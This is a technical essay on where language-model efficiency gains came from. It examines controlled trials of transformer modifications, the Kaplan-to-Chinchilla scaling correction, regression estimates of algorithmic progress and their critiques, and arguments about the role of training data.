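Training all models with one recipe favours the baseline, because the recipe suits a standard transformer. LayerScale, which multiplies each sub-layer's output by learned factors that start at 0.0001, may have needed longer training or a different starting value. Zhao and colleagues reply that tuning each method would bring back the unequal treatment they wanted to remove. Giving every method and the baseline the same tuning budget would avoid that. Gundlach and colleagues did this when they retuned the learning rate for each of their variants. But it would take much more compute, since a single run at 1.2 billion parameters took about 16 hours on eight accelerators.

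The trial also used texts of only 1,024 tokens, which makes it a poor test of long-context methods such as SSMax. The 3-billion-parameter models were trained on fewer than eight tokens per parameter, compared with about 19 for the smaller models, so the results at the larger size come from rather undertrained models.

The 19 modifications are also not a suitable sample for estimating a general success rate. Zhao and colleagues say they chose the set to cover particular categories. Three of the 19 are combinations that include QK-Norm, and another is a cap on attention scores that almost never took effect at this text length.

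### Two failures that developers use

Hyper-connections and attention residuals alter the residual connection. Hyper-connections keep several parallel copies of a token's vector and learn how to mix them. Attention residuals replace the plain sum of earlier outputs with a weighted mixture, so a layer can draw more on some earlier layers than on others. Both did badly in the Tencent trial, but developers report gains from closely related designs in much larger models.

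Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found in *mHC* that ordinary hyper-connections became unstable in a model with 27 billion parameters. Repeated mixing could amplify signals by a factor of nearly 3,000. The team reduced the maximum amplification to about 1.6 by requiring each mixing matrix to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to add up to one. Their version lowered the loss by 0.021 and raised the scores on all eight benchmarks, by 4.5 points on average, but increased training time by 6.7 per cent. DeepSeek later used it in the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

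The Tencent trial tested a different design. Zhao and colleagues used two paths, one of them a running average of earlier outputs, and left out the learned mixing between paths. In an ablation by Xie and colleagues, that mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, while the full set of hyper-connections lowered it by 0.027. The negative result is therefore weak evidence against the original idea. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the benefit may appear only at large scale, and cite DeepSeek-V3 as a model that uses hyper-connections. But Xie and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 among the models with ordinary residual connections.

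Attention residuals are harder to settle. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from the team behind the Kimi models, report in *Attention Residuals* that the method improved results on every task they evaluated. Their model had 48 billion parameters, used 3 billion per token, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 60 times as many as in the Tencent trial. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the report on a later Kimi model found small but consistent gains for about 4 per cent more training cost. Yandex also adopted the method, which is some evidence from outside the team that invented it.

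Zhao and colleagues say they checked their implementation line by line against the published equation. However, they divide the scores that determine the mixture by the square root of the vector's length (which is about 45 in the smaller model), while *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the formula without that divisor. The division could account for some of the damage, because it would keep the mixture close to an equal average unless the learned queries grew much larger.

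Controlled trials exist to check developers' own results, and the DeepSeek scores have no error bars. Still, a developer who uses a design in a large released model risks an expensive training run, so adoption is stronger evidence for the design than a favourable table in a paper.

### A low success rate and a falling one

Most new ideas may fail even in a young field with plenty left to find, and each of these studies gives a success rate for only one date.

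The success rates in the two studies do not establish a trend, because whether success became more or less common depends on how it is defined. Zhao and colleagues estimate that about five of the more than 40 modifications in the earlier study, or roughly one in eight, gave a meaningful improvement, though Narang and colleagues, who ran that study, give no such count. In the later study, the rate is about one in three if two standard deviations are enough, one in ten after the correction, and one in 19 if the method must also train stably at 3 billion parameters.

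The baselines differ as well. Zhao and colleagues describe their set of modifications as entirely separate from the earlier one, but GeGLU appears in both. It succeeded in 2021 against a baseline with ReLU but made no detectable difference in 2026 against a baseline with SwiGLU, which already provided nearly the same improvement.

A comparison within the Tencent trial avoids some of these problems. Excluding the combinations and the inactive cap, three of the five ideas from 2020 to 2022 beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, compared with three of the ten from 2024 to 2026. Researchers had had years to forget the weaker early ideas before anyone chose which ideas to test, so the lower share for recent ideas may not reflect a decline. Softpick and HybridNorm, both from 2025, produced the two largest gains at 1.2 billion parameters.

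A success rate also doesn't measure how large each success was or how much effort it took. A better test would sample ideas at random from each year's papers, compare them with both that year's standard model and a fixed older one, and record the effort behind each idea.

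## The correction from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute must choose how large to make the model and how much text to train it on. In the early 2020s, many developers trained models that were much too large for the amount of text they used. Correcting the balance required no change to the transformer, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale, more than any single refinement they tested.

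### Model size against training text

For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, training compute is roughly $C = 6ND$, so doubling the model's size at a fixed budget halves the amount of text it can be trained on. A model that is too small cannot capture enough of the patterns in the text, and one that is too large is trained on too little text to make good use of its parameters. Developers need to know how the best size between these extremes changes as budgets grow.

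Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the first influential answer to how compute should be split between model size and training text. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that, for a compute budget $C$, the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of text as $C^{0.27}$. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text.

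Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and the number of training tokens should grow in about equal proportion as compute increases. Their three estimation methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for the growth of optimal model size with compute. Under equal scaling, parameters and tokens each grow about 3.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, so the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter. Under the Kaplan rule, the ratio falls by a factor of 2.9 for the same increase.

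### Gopher and Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested their rule against the company's earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. They used nearly the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Their third method fits the loss with a formula:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

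The first term is the floor on the loss, the second comes from the model's limited size, and the third from limited training text. For the two models it gives

$$\text{Gopher: } 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993 \qquad \text{Chinchilla: } 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937$$

Nearly all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Cutting the model to a quarter of its size raised the loss by 0.031, while the additional text lowered it by 0.088.

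Chinchilla also outscored Gopher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, by 67.6 to 60.0 per cent, and on 62 BIG-bench tasks, by 65.1 to 54.4 per cent. Because it was smaller, it needed less compute to run, which a measure of training compute doesn't count. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of allocation, because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, a modified tokenizer and a slightly different mixture of data, and by the $6ND$ approximation it used 17 per cent more training compute.

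The formula itself also contained errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot, and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. Rounding the exponents for publication made the fit worse. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods and the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues actually used. The corrected fit agrees with the 20:

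$$L(N,D) = 1.817 + \frac{482.0}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085.4}{D^{0.366}}$$

The correction supports the rule but shrinks the benefit of following it. The predicted losses become 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a difference of 0.026 instead of 0.057. A well-balanced model would have needed half of Gopher's compute to match its loss under the corrected constants, compared with about a quarter under the original ones.

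### Why the first rule was wrong

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the Kaplan result and then removed its flaws one at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows.

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan-style training and counting | 0.835 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 |
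| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer settings for each size, with no decay | 0.497 |

The first flaw was that Kaplan and colleagues didn't count the parameters that turn tokens into vectors, or the compute of the last layer, which turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These are a small share of the total in a large model, but the last layer accounted for about 90 per cent of the compute in the smallest models Porian and colleagues trained.

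Leaving parameters out of the count distorts the exponent if the share left out shrinks as models grow. Suppose the best model size really grows tenfold when compute grows a hundredfold, an exponent of 0.5. If the count misses 80 per cent of the smaller model's parameters and 20 per cent of the larger model's, model size appears to grow 40-fold and compute 400-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.62.

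The other two flaws made small models look worse than they were. Every model had a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, so small models had to train on more text than they needed to finish it. Each update also used a large batch of text, which left small models with only a few hundred updates. Both problems shrank as models grew, so larger models seemed to need little additional text.

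Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues lowered the learning rate on the same long schedule in all their runs, so a loss measured partway through a run came from a model whose learning rate was still high. This does raise the loss, but matching the schedule to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the exponent in the last row of the table is 0.497 without any learning-rate decay. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published in 2026, still gives a related explanation, that the error came from extrapolating from the early part of training. The experiments of Porian and colleagues are evidence against that too, since their final setup also took measurements partway through longer runs.

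Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They took the Chinchilla loss formula, left out the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues had left out, and simulated models of the sizes used in 2020. This gave an exponent of 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. In experiments with models of under 5 million parameters, they found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they made the same exclusion.

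They regard counting as the main cause, but in the table above it explains less than half of the gap. Part of the disagreement arises because the two groups are explaining different exponents. Kaplan and colleagues' raw fit had an exponent of 0.88, which they lowered to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size. Porian and colleagues start near the raw figure, while Pearce and Song try to account for the adjusted one.

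These results also suggest that the correct rule was not especially hard to find. Porian and colleagues recovered it using models of at most 901 million parameters, which is within the range of sizes studied in 2020, and at most about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training per measurement. They had the advantage of knowing which answer to look for, but the delay still seems to have come from a mistake that few people checked rather than from a shortage of easy improvements.

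### A gain that grows but comes only once

Gundlach and colleagues calculate the value of the correction by treating the Chinchilla formula as true. For a given compute budget, they work out the loss of a model that follows the Kaplan rule, then the compute that a well-balanced model would need to reach the same loss. The compute-equivalent gain is the given budget divided by that smaller amount of compute. They use the original rounded constants. The table below shows the same calculation at several budgets, with both the original and the corrected constants.

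| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter under the Kaplan rule | Gain, original constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 23 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²¹ | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 10²² | 1.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 0.9 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 10²³ | 0.3 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.1 | 18 | 7.7 |

The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules agree at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, where both recommend around 20 tokens per parameter. Above that scale, the Kaplan rule moves further from the best ratio as compute increases, so the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule grows. The figure of 3.7 is for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023. With the corrected constants, it falls to 2.3.

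A developer can correct the ratio of parameters to training text only once. At the best ratio, any further shift between the two raises the loss, so the gain over an already balanced model is a factor of 1 at every budget. The growing gains in the table are all measured against the Kaplan rule, so they grow only because compute increases, as they did for the mixture-of-experts models measured against an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. A developer growing at that rate from 10²³ FLOP, and changing nothing else after adopting the Chinchilla rule, would appear to become about 50 per cent more efficient every year.

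Developers' actual gain was probably smaller than these figures, because few followed the Kaplan rule exactly. At Gopher's compute budget, the version of the rule that Gundlach and colleagues use gives about 720 billion parameters and 116 billion tokens. With the corrected constants, such a model would have wasted more than five-sixths of its compute, while Gopher wasted about half. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which recipe many developers used.

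Researchers have also interpreted the rule differently. At 10²¹ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' version gives 7.7 billion parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues' reading gives 4.68 billion. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters at that budget, the smaller one did better, as their own rule predicted. The difference is about 0.01 in loss under the corrected formula, equivalent to roughly 10 per cent of the compute.

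Other parts of a training recipe can outweigh the effect of misallocating compute. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares the Gopher family with Cerebras-GPT, whose models were trained at the Chinchilla ratio. Gopher reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with roughly a tenth of the compute. This is an informal comparison on one benchmark, but the tenfold advantage is much larger than the factor of two that Gopher lost through poor allocation.

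### Training past the Chinchilla point

The Chinchilla ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers also pay to run the model after training, at about $2N$ operations per token, so a smaller model saves money every time someone uses it. Many developers therefore train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which is known as overtraining. Epoch AI lists about 96 tokens per parameter for Qwen2-72B, released in 2024. The practice isn't uniform, as Epoch AI lists about 26 for Nemotron-4 340B, released the same month.

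The corrected formula shows why overtraining can save compute overall. A model with half of Chinchilla's parameters could reach the same loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take 30 per cent more compute, but the model would then need half as much to process each token. This would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. However, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla's loss with any amount of text.

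This change looks like a step backwards when measured by training compute, because the half-sized model has a compute-equivalent gain of 0.77 over Chinchilla. But the smaller model may be much cheaper over its lifetime.

The case for overtraining is stronger when a model makes several attempts at each problem, because a smaller model can make more attempts for the same money. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) jointly chooses model size, the amount of training text and the computation per answer, with separate budgets for training and use. Its calculations favoured overtrained models, and models trained in that range did better at several fixed budgets for use. The advantage remained after post-training, even though overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also describes developers moving away from the earlier rules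 as models use more computation at answer time.

### Room for further corrections

For ordinary transformers judged by loss at fixed training compute, there is little left to gain from better allocation of compute between parameters and data, because loss changes slowly near the best ratio of tokens to parameters. By the corrected formula, missing that ratio by a factor of two raises the compute needed by about 4 per cent, and missing it by a factor of ten raises it by about 60 per cent. The Kaplan error mattered because its exponent was off by 0.23, which took developers further from the best ratio with every increase in scale. An error of 0.03 would waste less than 2 per cent of the compute after a thousandfold increase.

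The exponent also seems fairly secure. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold even when the inputs are changed substantially, although some systematic errors could make the best ratio change with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in their data, suggesting that the best models at very large budgets might be smaller than their rule predicts.

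This line of research is narrow, and developers have nearly reached the limit of what it can gain them. But that limit applies to one objective and one kind of model, and changing either creates a new allocation problem. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work at DeepSeek suggesting that fewer tokens per parameter are best when the data are better. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses the best model size when new text is limited, and allocation by cost. Mixture-of-experts models need their own rule because their total parameter count does not determine the compute used per token.

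Each of these changes could bring another one-off gain, but its size would depend on how badly developers had been allocating compute. The 2022 correction was large because developers had extrapolated a wrong exponent across several orders of magnitude. Developers who now fit a new rule near the scale where they will use it should have much smaller errors to correct.

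## Where the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023 came from

Researchers have estimated the gains from the Chinchilla correction and from the refinements to the transformer block separately. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the gain from all improvements together. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold every year, or 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, with no sign of a slowdown. This is far more than the known changes would suggest. If the gain came from a steady stream of new ideas, it would count heavily against the claim that researchers found most of the gains in transformer design soon after 2017. But later experiments suggest that most of the trend came from two changes whose value grew as developers used more compute.

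### A scaling law with a time trend

Ho and colleagues collected published results for language models tested on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. For 231 models, they had the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters $N$ and the amount of training text $D$. They fitted a formula like the Chinchilla one, with an added term for the year $Y$:

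$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are above zero, a later model has a lower loss than an earlier one of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Dividing $b$ by $\beta$ converts the improvement into extra data. The fit gave $b = 0.036$ and $\beta = 0.040$, so a year of progress was equivalent to multiplying the training text by $e^{0.9}$, or about 2.5. The equivalent factor for parameters was only 1.06. This split is unreliable because neither time trend differs significantly from zero on its own, but the estimate of the combined rate is more reliable. In the preferred version of the model, the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

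Over nine years, that interval corresponds to a total gain of about 190-fold to 17-million-fold. The central figure is also sensitive to small changes in the halving time, since 8.4 months gives a 7,400-fold gain and 7.5 months gives 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation and note that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

The paper tested for a slowdown by letting the rate of progress change once, at the start of a chosen year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff in every case, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. The paper describes the test as statistically under-powered, so it could have missed a moderate slowdown.

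Algorithms accounted for a shrinking share of the improvement. Ho and colleagues estimated each factor's share using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this measure, algorithms contributed about 41 per cent of the improvement from a recurrent network of 2012 to an LSTM of 2016, but only 7 per cent from a transformer of 2018 to GPT-3. Fishing-out could produce this pattern, but so could faster growth in compute. Besiroglu prefers the second explanation, and told MIT's computer science laboratory that algorithmic progress had stayed at a roughly constant rate while compute grew substantially.

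### When developers choose their own scale

The formula treats all developers in a given year as equally efficient. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) objects that efficiency differs between developers and probably affects how much data and compute they use. The regression doesn't measure these differences, so it attributes their effects to whatever varies with them.

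If the developers with the best methods also have the largest datasets, the fit overstates the value of data and understates progress. These errors reverse if a developer with better methods can lead the field without much data. In a simulation with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, Whitfill set true progress at 45 per cent a year. The regression estimated 16.5 per cent when the correlation between hidden efficiency and dataset size was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5.

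Whitfill suspects the estimate is overstated, because controlled experiments put $\beta$ at about 0.37, nine times the fitted value. Since the rate of progress is $b/\beta$, a first-pass correction would divide the rate by nine. The rate is in the exponent, so the factor of 22,000 would shrink to its ninth root, about 3.

But selection can't account for a correction that large, even in Whitfill's model. According to the formulas in the note's proof, selection that makes $\beta$ too small also makes $b$ too large, because the fit counts improvements from more data as progress over time. If selection alone made $\beta$ too small by 0.33, true progress would have to be negative unless datasets grew by less than about 12 per cent a year. The simulation results imply that they grew about 2.6-fold a year.

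Something else must explain much of the difference in $\beta$, and Whitfill acknowledges that there could be many reasons. Ho and colleagues point to their data, in which most models fall in a range where it is hard to tell a steep scaling curve from a shallow one. The objection still has force, and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He gives a wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, calculated from updated data.

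### Three families of small models

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models: modern transformers, early-style transformers with the four refinements reverted, and LSTMs. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. All used the same web text and tokenizer, with 40 training tokens per parameter, and the researchers tuned learning rates separately for each family.

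The LSTM followed a strong recipe from 2017, except that Gundlach and colleagues removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to prevent overfitting. They had found that a small LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without dropout and 6.5 with it. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size.

For each family, they fitted a curve of the form $L - 1.9 = A \times C^{-\alpha}$ to the best loss reached at each level of compute $C$.

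| Family | $A$ | $\alpha$ | Loss above the floor removed by doubling compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 6.2% |
| Early-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 6.0% |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 4.5% |

The four refinements barely changed the exponent, while the move from LSTM to transformer raised it by about a third. Earlier evidence on whether architecture can change the exponent is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models that also found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs, and other studies that found little change in the exponent across architectures.

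### Rebuilding the total

When two curves have different exponents, the compute-equivalent gain depends on scale. Setting the loss of an LSTM equal to that of a transformer trained on $C_T$ operations gives

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{LSTM}}}{C_T} = \left(\frac{A_{\mathrm{LSTM}}}{A_T}\right)^{1/\alpha_{\mathrm{LSTM}}} C_T^{\;\alpha_T/\alpha_{\mathrm{LSTM}}-1}$$

For the early-style transformer, the last exponent is about 0.33, so the gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

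Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that, at their 2023 scale of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute as an early-style transformer trained on a well-balanced amount of text. They attribute a factor of 3.7 to the Chinchilla correction, which leaves a factor of 352 for the transformer itself. The refinements and mixture-of-experts layers add a factor of 2.6, most of it from an estimate of 2 for mixture-of-experts that they took from other papers. Multiplying the three factors gives a total gain of about 3,360.

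| Step | Gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan allocation | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla allocation | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Refinements and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |

Because the gains multiply, it is natural to measure each step's share in doublings (that is, by taking logarithms), and the first two steps account for 88 per cent of the doublings. The 352 is a remainder and was not measured separately. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the second step would shrink to 2.3 and the first would grow to about 570, leaving the total unchanged.

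Larger figures from an earlier version of the paper still circulate. For example, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) quotes a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025, which happens to be close to Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate. The current version covers progress only up to 2023 and leaves more of that estimate unexplained.

A developer with little compute would have gained far less. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the measured gain over an LSTM is 7.9-fold, and adding other papers' estimates for mixture-of-experts, better datasets and better tokenizers raises it to about 76-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gain from algorithms at 10¹⁶ FLOP could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give in a decade.

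The two steps that followed the transformer together increased efficiency about tenfold. Spread over the six years from 2017 to 2023, that is a gain of 46 per cent a year, compared with the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues reported. Fishing-out would produce one huge jump followed by years of smaller gains, but a field with rare breakthroughs would also show smaller gains in the years between them. A single jump is not enough evidence to distinguish the two explanations.

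### A growth rate that depends on the reference algorithm

The curves also explain why mixture-of-experts transformers appear to improve by 63 per cent a year against an LSTM but not at all against an ordinary transformer. When compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the advantage over an LSTM grows each year by a factor of 4.1 to the power 0.33, or about 1.6. The advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant because both kinds of transformer have the same exponent in this calculation.

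The trend that Ho and colleagues found could therefore have continued for years after the supply of new ideas dried up. Their estimate of the transformer's value fits this explanation. They put it at 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, because their model lets the transformer lower the loss by a fixed percentage and gives it the same scaling exponents as older designs. Any further advantage that appears at scale has to go somewhere else in the formula, and the time trend is the obvious place. (Gundlach and colleagues credit Ho and colleagues with an estimate of about 60, but that number seems to come from an earlier comparison of translation models that Ho and colleagues cite.)

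One reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* doubted that the method would make this mistake. After 2018, the dataset contains many models of different sizes and dates, so a regression should be able to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. If later models did no better with the same compute, the regression should find no progress.

The regression can separate the effect of scale from progress over time only if its exponents are right. If its curve for transformers is too shallow, large models do better than it predicts, and since large models also tend to be recent, the regression can attribute the effect of their size to progress over time. Ho and colleagues tested versions with exponents that change over time, and these predicted the data nearly as well as the preferred one, so the data can't settle which is right. When they left out all transformers, the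 halving time was 8.8 months, close to the main result. This is not strong evidence against the scale explanation, because the interval was so wide that it included no progress at all.

The zero growth in the example also depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts gives a constant gain of 2. Forethought cites two later studies that estimated gains of 7 at 10²² FLOP and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both found that the gain rises with compute. If so, mixture-of-experts models would appear to improve every year against ordinary transformers too, again without any new invention. Replacing the 2 with a 7 in the reconstruction would raise the total to nearly 12,000.

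### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The figure of 3,360 depends on extrapolating the loss of an LSTM that no one has trained. To match the early-style transformer at 2023 scale, an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight orders of magnitude more than the roughly 10¹⁷ used by the largest one in the experiments. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho criticized the paper's earlier version for extrapolating over five orders of magnitude and pointed out that scale-dependence might itself change with scale.

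Small errors in the exponents can therefore greatly change the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, while keeping the LSTM's predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the gain throughout, so the ranking of causes is much more certain than the total.

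Because the gains vary with scale, the estimate also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. The reconstruction estimates how much compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained on 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If we instead estimate how much compute a transformer would need to match an LSTM trained on that amount, the fitted curves give a gain from LSTM to early-style transformer of a factor of about 230 instead of 1,300, and the total gain falls to about 600. The first comparison is more relevant to the models developers built in 2023, but it requires a longer extrapolation.

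The LSTM baseline could be too weak or too strong. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years learning to scale transformers, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. A single layer worked best at small sizes but may be a poor choice for a large LSTM. On the other hand, the short training sequences probably reduce the transformer's measured advantage, since transformers tend to make better use of long texts.

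The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, errors in the exponents or a long tail of small innovations could make up the difference. The size of this gap means little, however, because the 22,000 estimate could be anywhere from 190 to 17 million. Gundlach and colleagues also describe both totals as covering 2012 to 2023, but the 22,000 starts in 2014. Extending a halving time of eight months back to 2012 would raise it to about 93,000 and the gap to a factor of 28.

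A simpler comparison in the appendix of Ho and colleagues' paper is harder to reconcile with slow progress after 2018. It measures how much compute later models needed to roughly match the loss of a well-known model, such as GPT-2. Between 2019 and 2023, that compute halved every 6 to 15 months, depending on the target, which is at least a ninefold reduction in four years. Growth in the transformer's advantage over the LSTM can't explain this reduction, because the target is fixed and the comparison doesn't involve the LSTM. At GPT-2's scale, the Chinchilla correction (which Ho and colleagues put at 1.75 there), the refinements and mixture-of-experts together account for less than a fivefold reduction.

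The rest must have come from better data or from improvements missing from the reconstruction. Ho and colleagues don't rely on this comparison, because it uses few models and the rate changes by a factor of 2.5 depending on the target chosen. Still, it suggests that the experiments missed something useful.

### Progress since 2018 beyond the two large changes

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have probably raised efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year. He allows a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and another 2 for ideas outside their paper. He leaves out methods for handling long texts, tuning for particular hardware, better data and post-training,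 some of which he considers very important. Byrnes says he is far from an expert on the subject, and he raised his estimate from a factor of 3 to 5 after readers objected to his first version.

Byrnes checks his estimate against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs about $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from tuning for hardware and 8 from better data. He picked these factors to fit the total, so the check shows only that his estimate is possible.

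The most detailed reply argued that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six of the more than 40 innovations the field had produced. It listed many that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot use in their models, and claimed that one of them, the optimizer Muon, roughly doubles efficiency by itself. One of the paper's authors answered that they knew of these ideas and considered them important, but the paper set out to explain the estimate of Ho and colleagues, which ends in early 2023. The paper's small total for refinements is therefore not evidence that later gains were small. Another commenter argued that experiments on such small models could easily miss gains that appear in larger ones. Byrnes agreed that minor inaccuracies were likely, but the commenter thought the errors could be large enough to make his estimate too low.

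In another exchange, Byrnes said he would be surprised if algorithmic progress were much faster now than in 2020, because there was presumably more low-hanging fruit then. One commenter replied that the number of researchers has grown, which could offset the harder search, and another would not be surprised if progress had sped up considerably. Both sides can accept that ideas have become harder to find, but they disagree about whether research effort has grown enough to compensate. Neither the curves fitted to past models nor the experiments on small models measure that effort.

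## Data and post-training against model design

The measured changes to model design do not explain all of the progress since 2018. Better training data could explain much of the rest, but the case for it rests on evidence from outside the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. They ran no experiments with different datasets and took their figure for data from earlier papers. Fogelson, a co-author, has since told readers that the paper does not claim data must fill the gap.

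### Millidge's argument

In August 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge made what Epoch AI considers the best argument for attributing progress to data. Forecasters usually divide progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever compute doesn't explain. Millidge objects that the remainder includes every improvement in data. Apart from reinforcement learning on checkable answers and better recipes for the late stages of pretraining, he sees only minor algorithmic improvements in recent years, such as QK-Norm and finer-grained mixture-of-experts layers.

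Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. He describes its architecture and training setup as practically identical to those of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, and attributes its far better performance to a larger dataset that more closely matches the tasks people test. He also cites Phi, a series of small Microsoft models that do well for their size. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, each have revenue of around $1 billion a year, much of it apparently from AI developers. Millidge points out that no developer has released a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data, so outsiders see data and scale improve together and tend to credit scale.

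These examples don't isolate the effect of data. Qwen3 was trained on more text than Llama 2, so at equal model size its training also used more compute, and it benefited from newer post-training methods. High spending shows that developers expect a return, but they might also spend more if good data were becoming harder to get. Millidge says he offers no detailed evidence.

He also thinks design had begun to matter more again by 2025. Developers had adopted larger changes to the architecture, such as DeepSeek's compressed form of attention, and the new optimizer Muon was coming into wider use. He thinks that between 2022 and 2024 they had mostly scaled up an unchanged design and improved the data. If he is right, the gains from design in those years may have been small both because developers put their effort elsewhere and because few improvements were left to find.

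### Seven recipes and seven datasets

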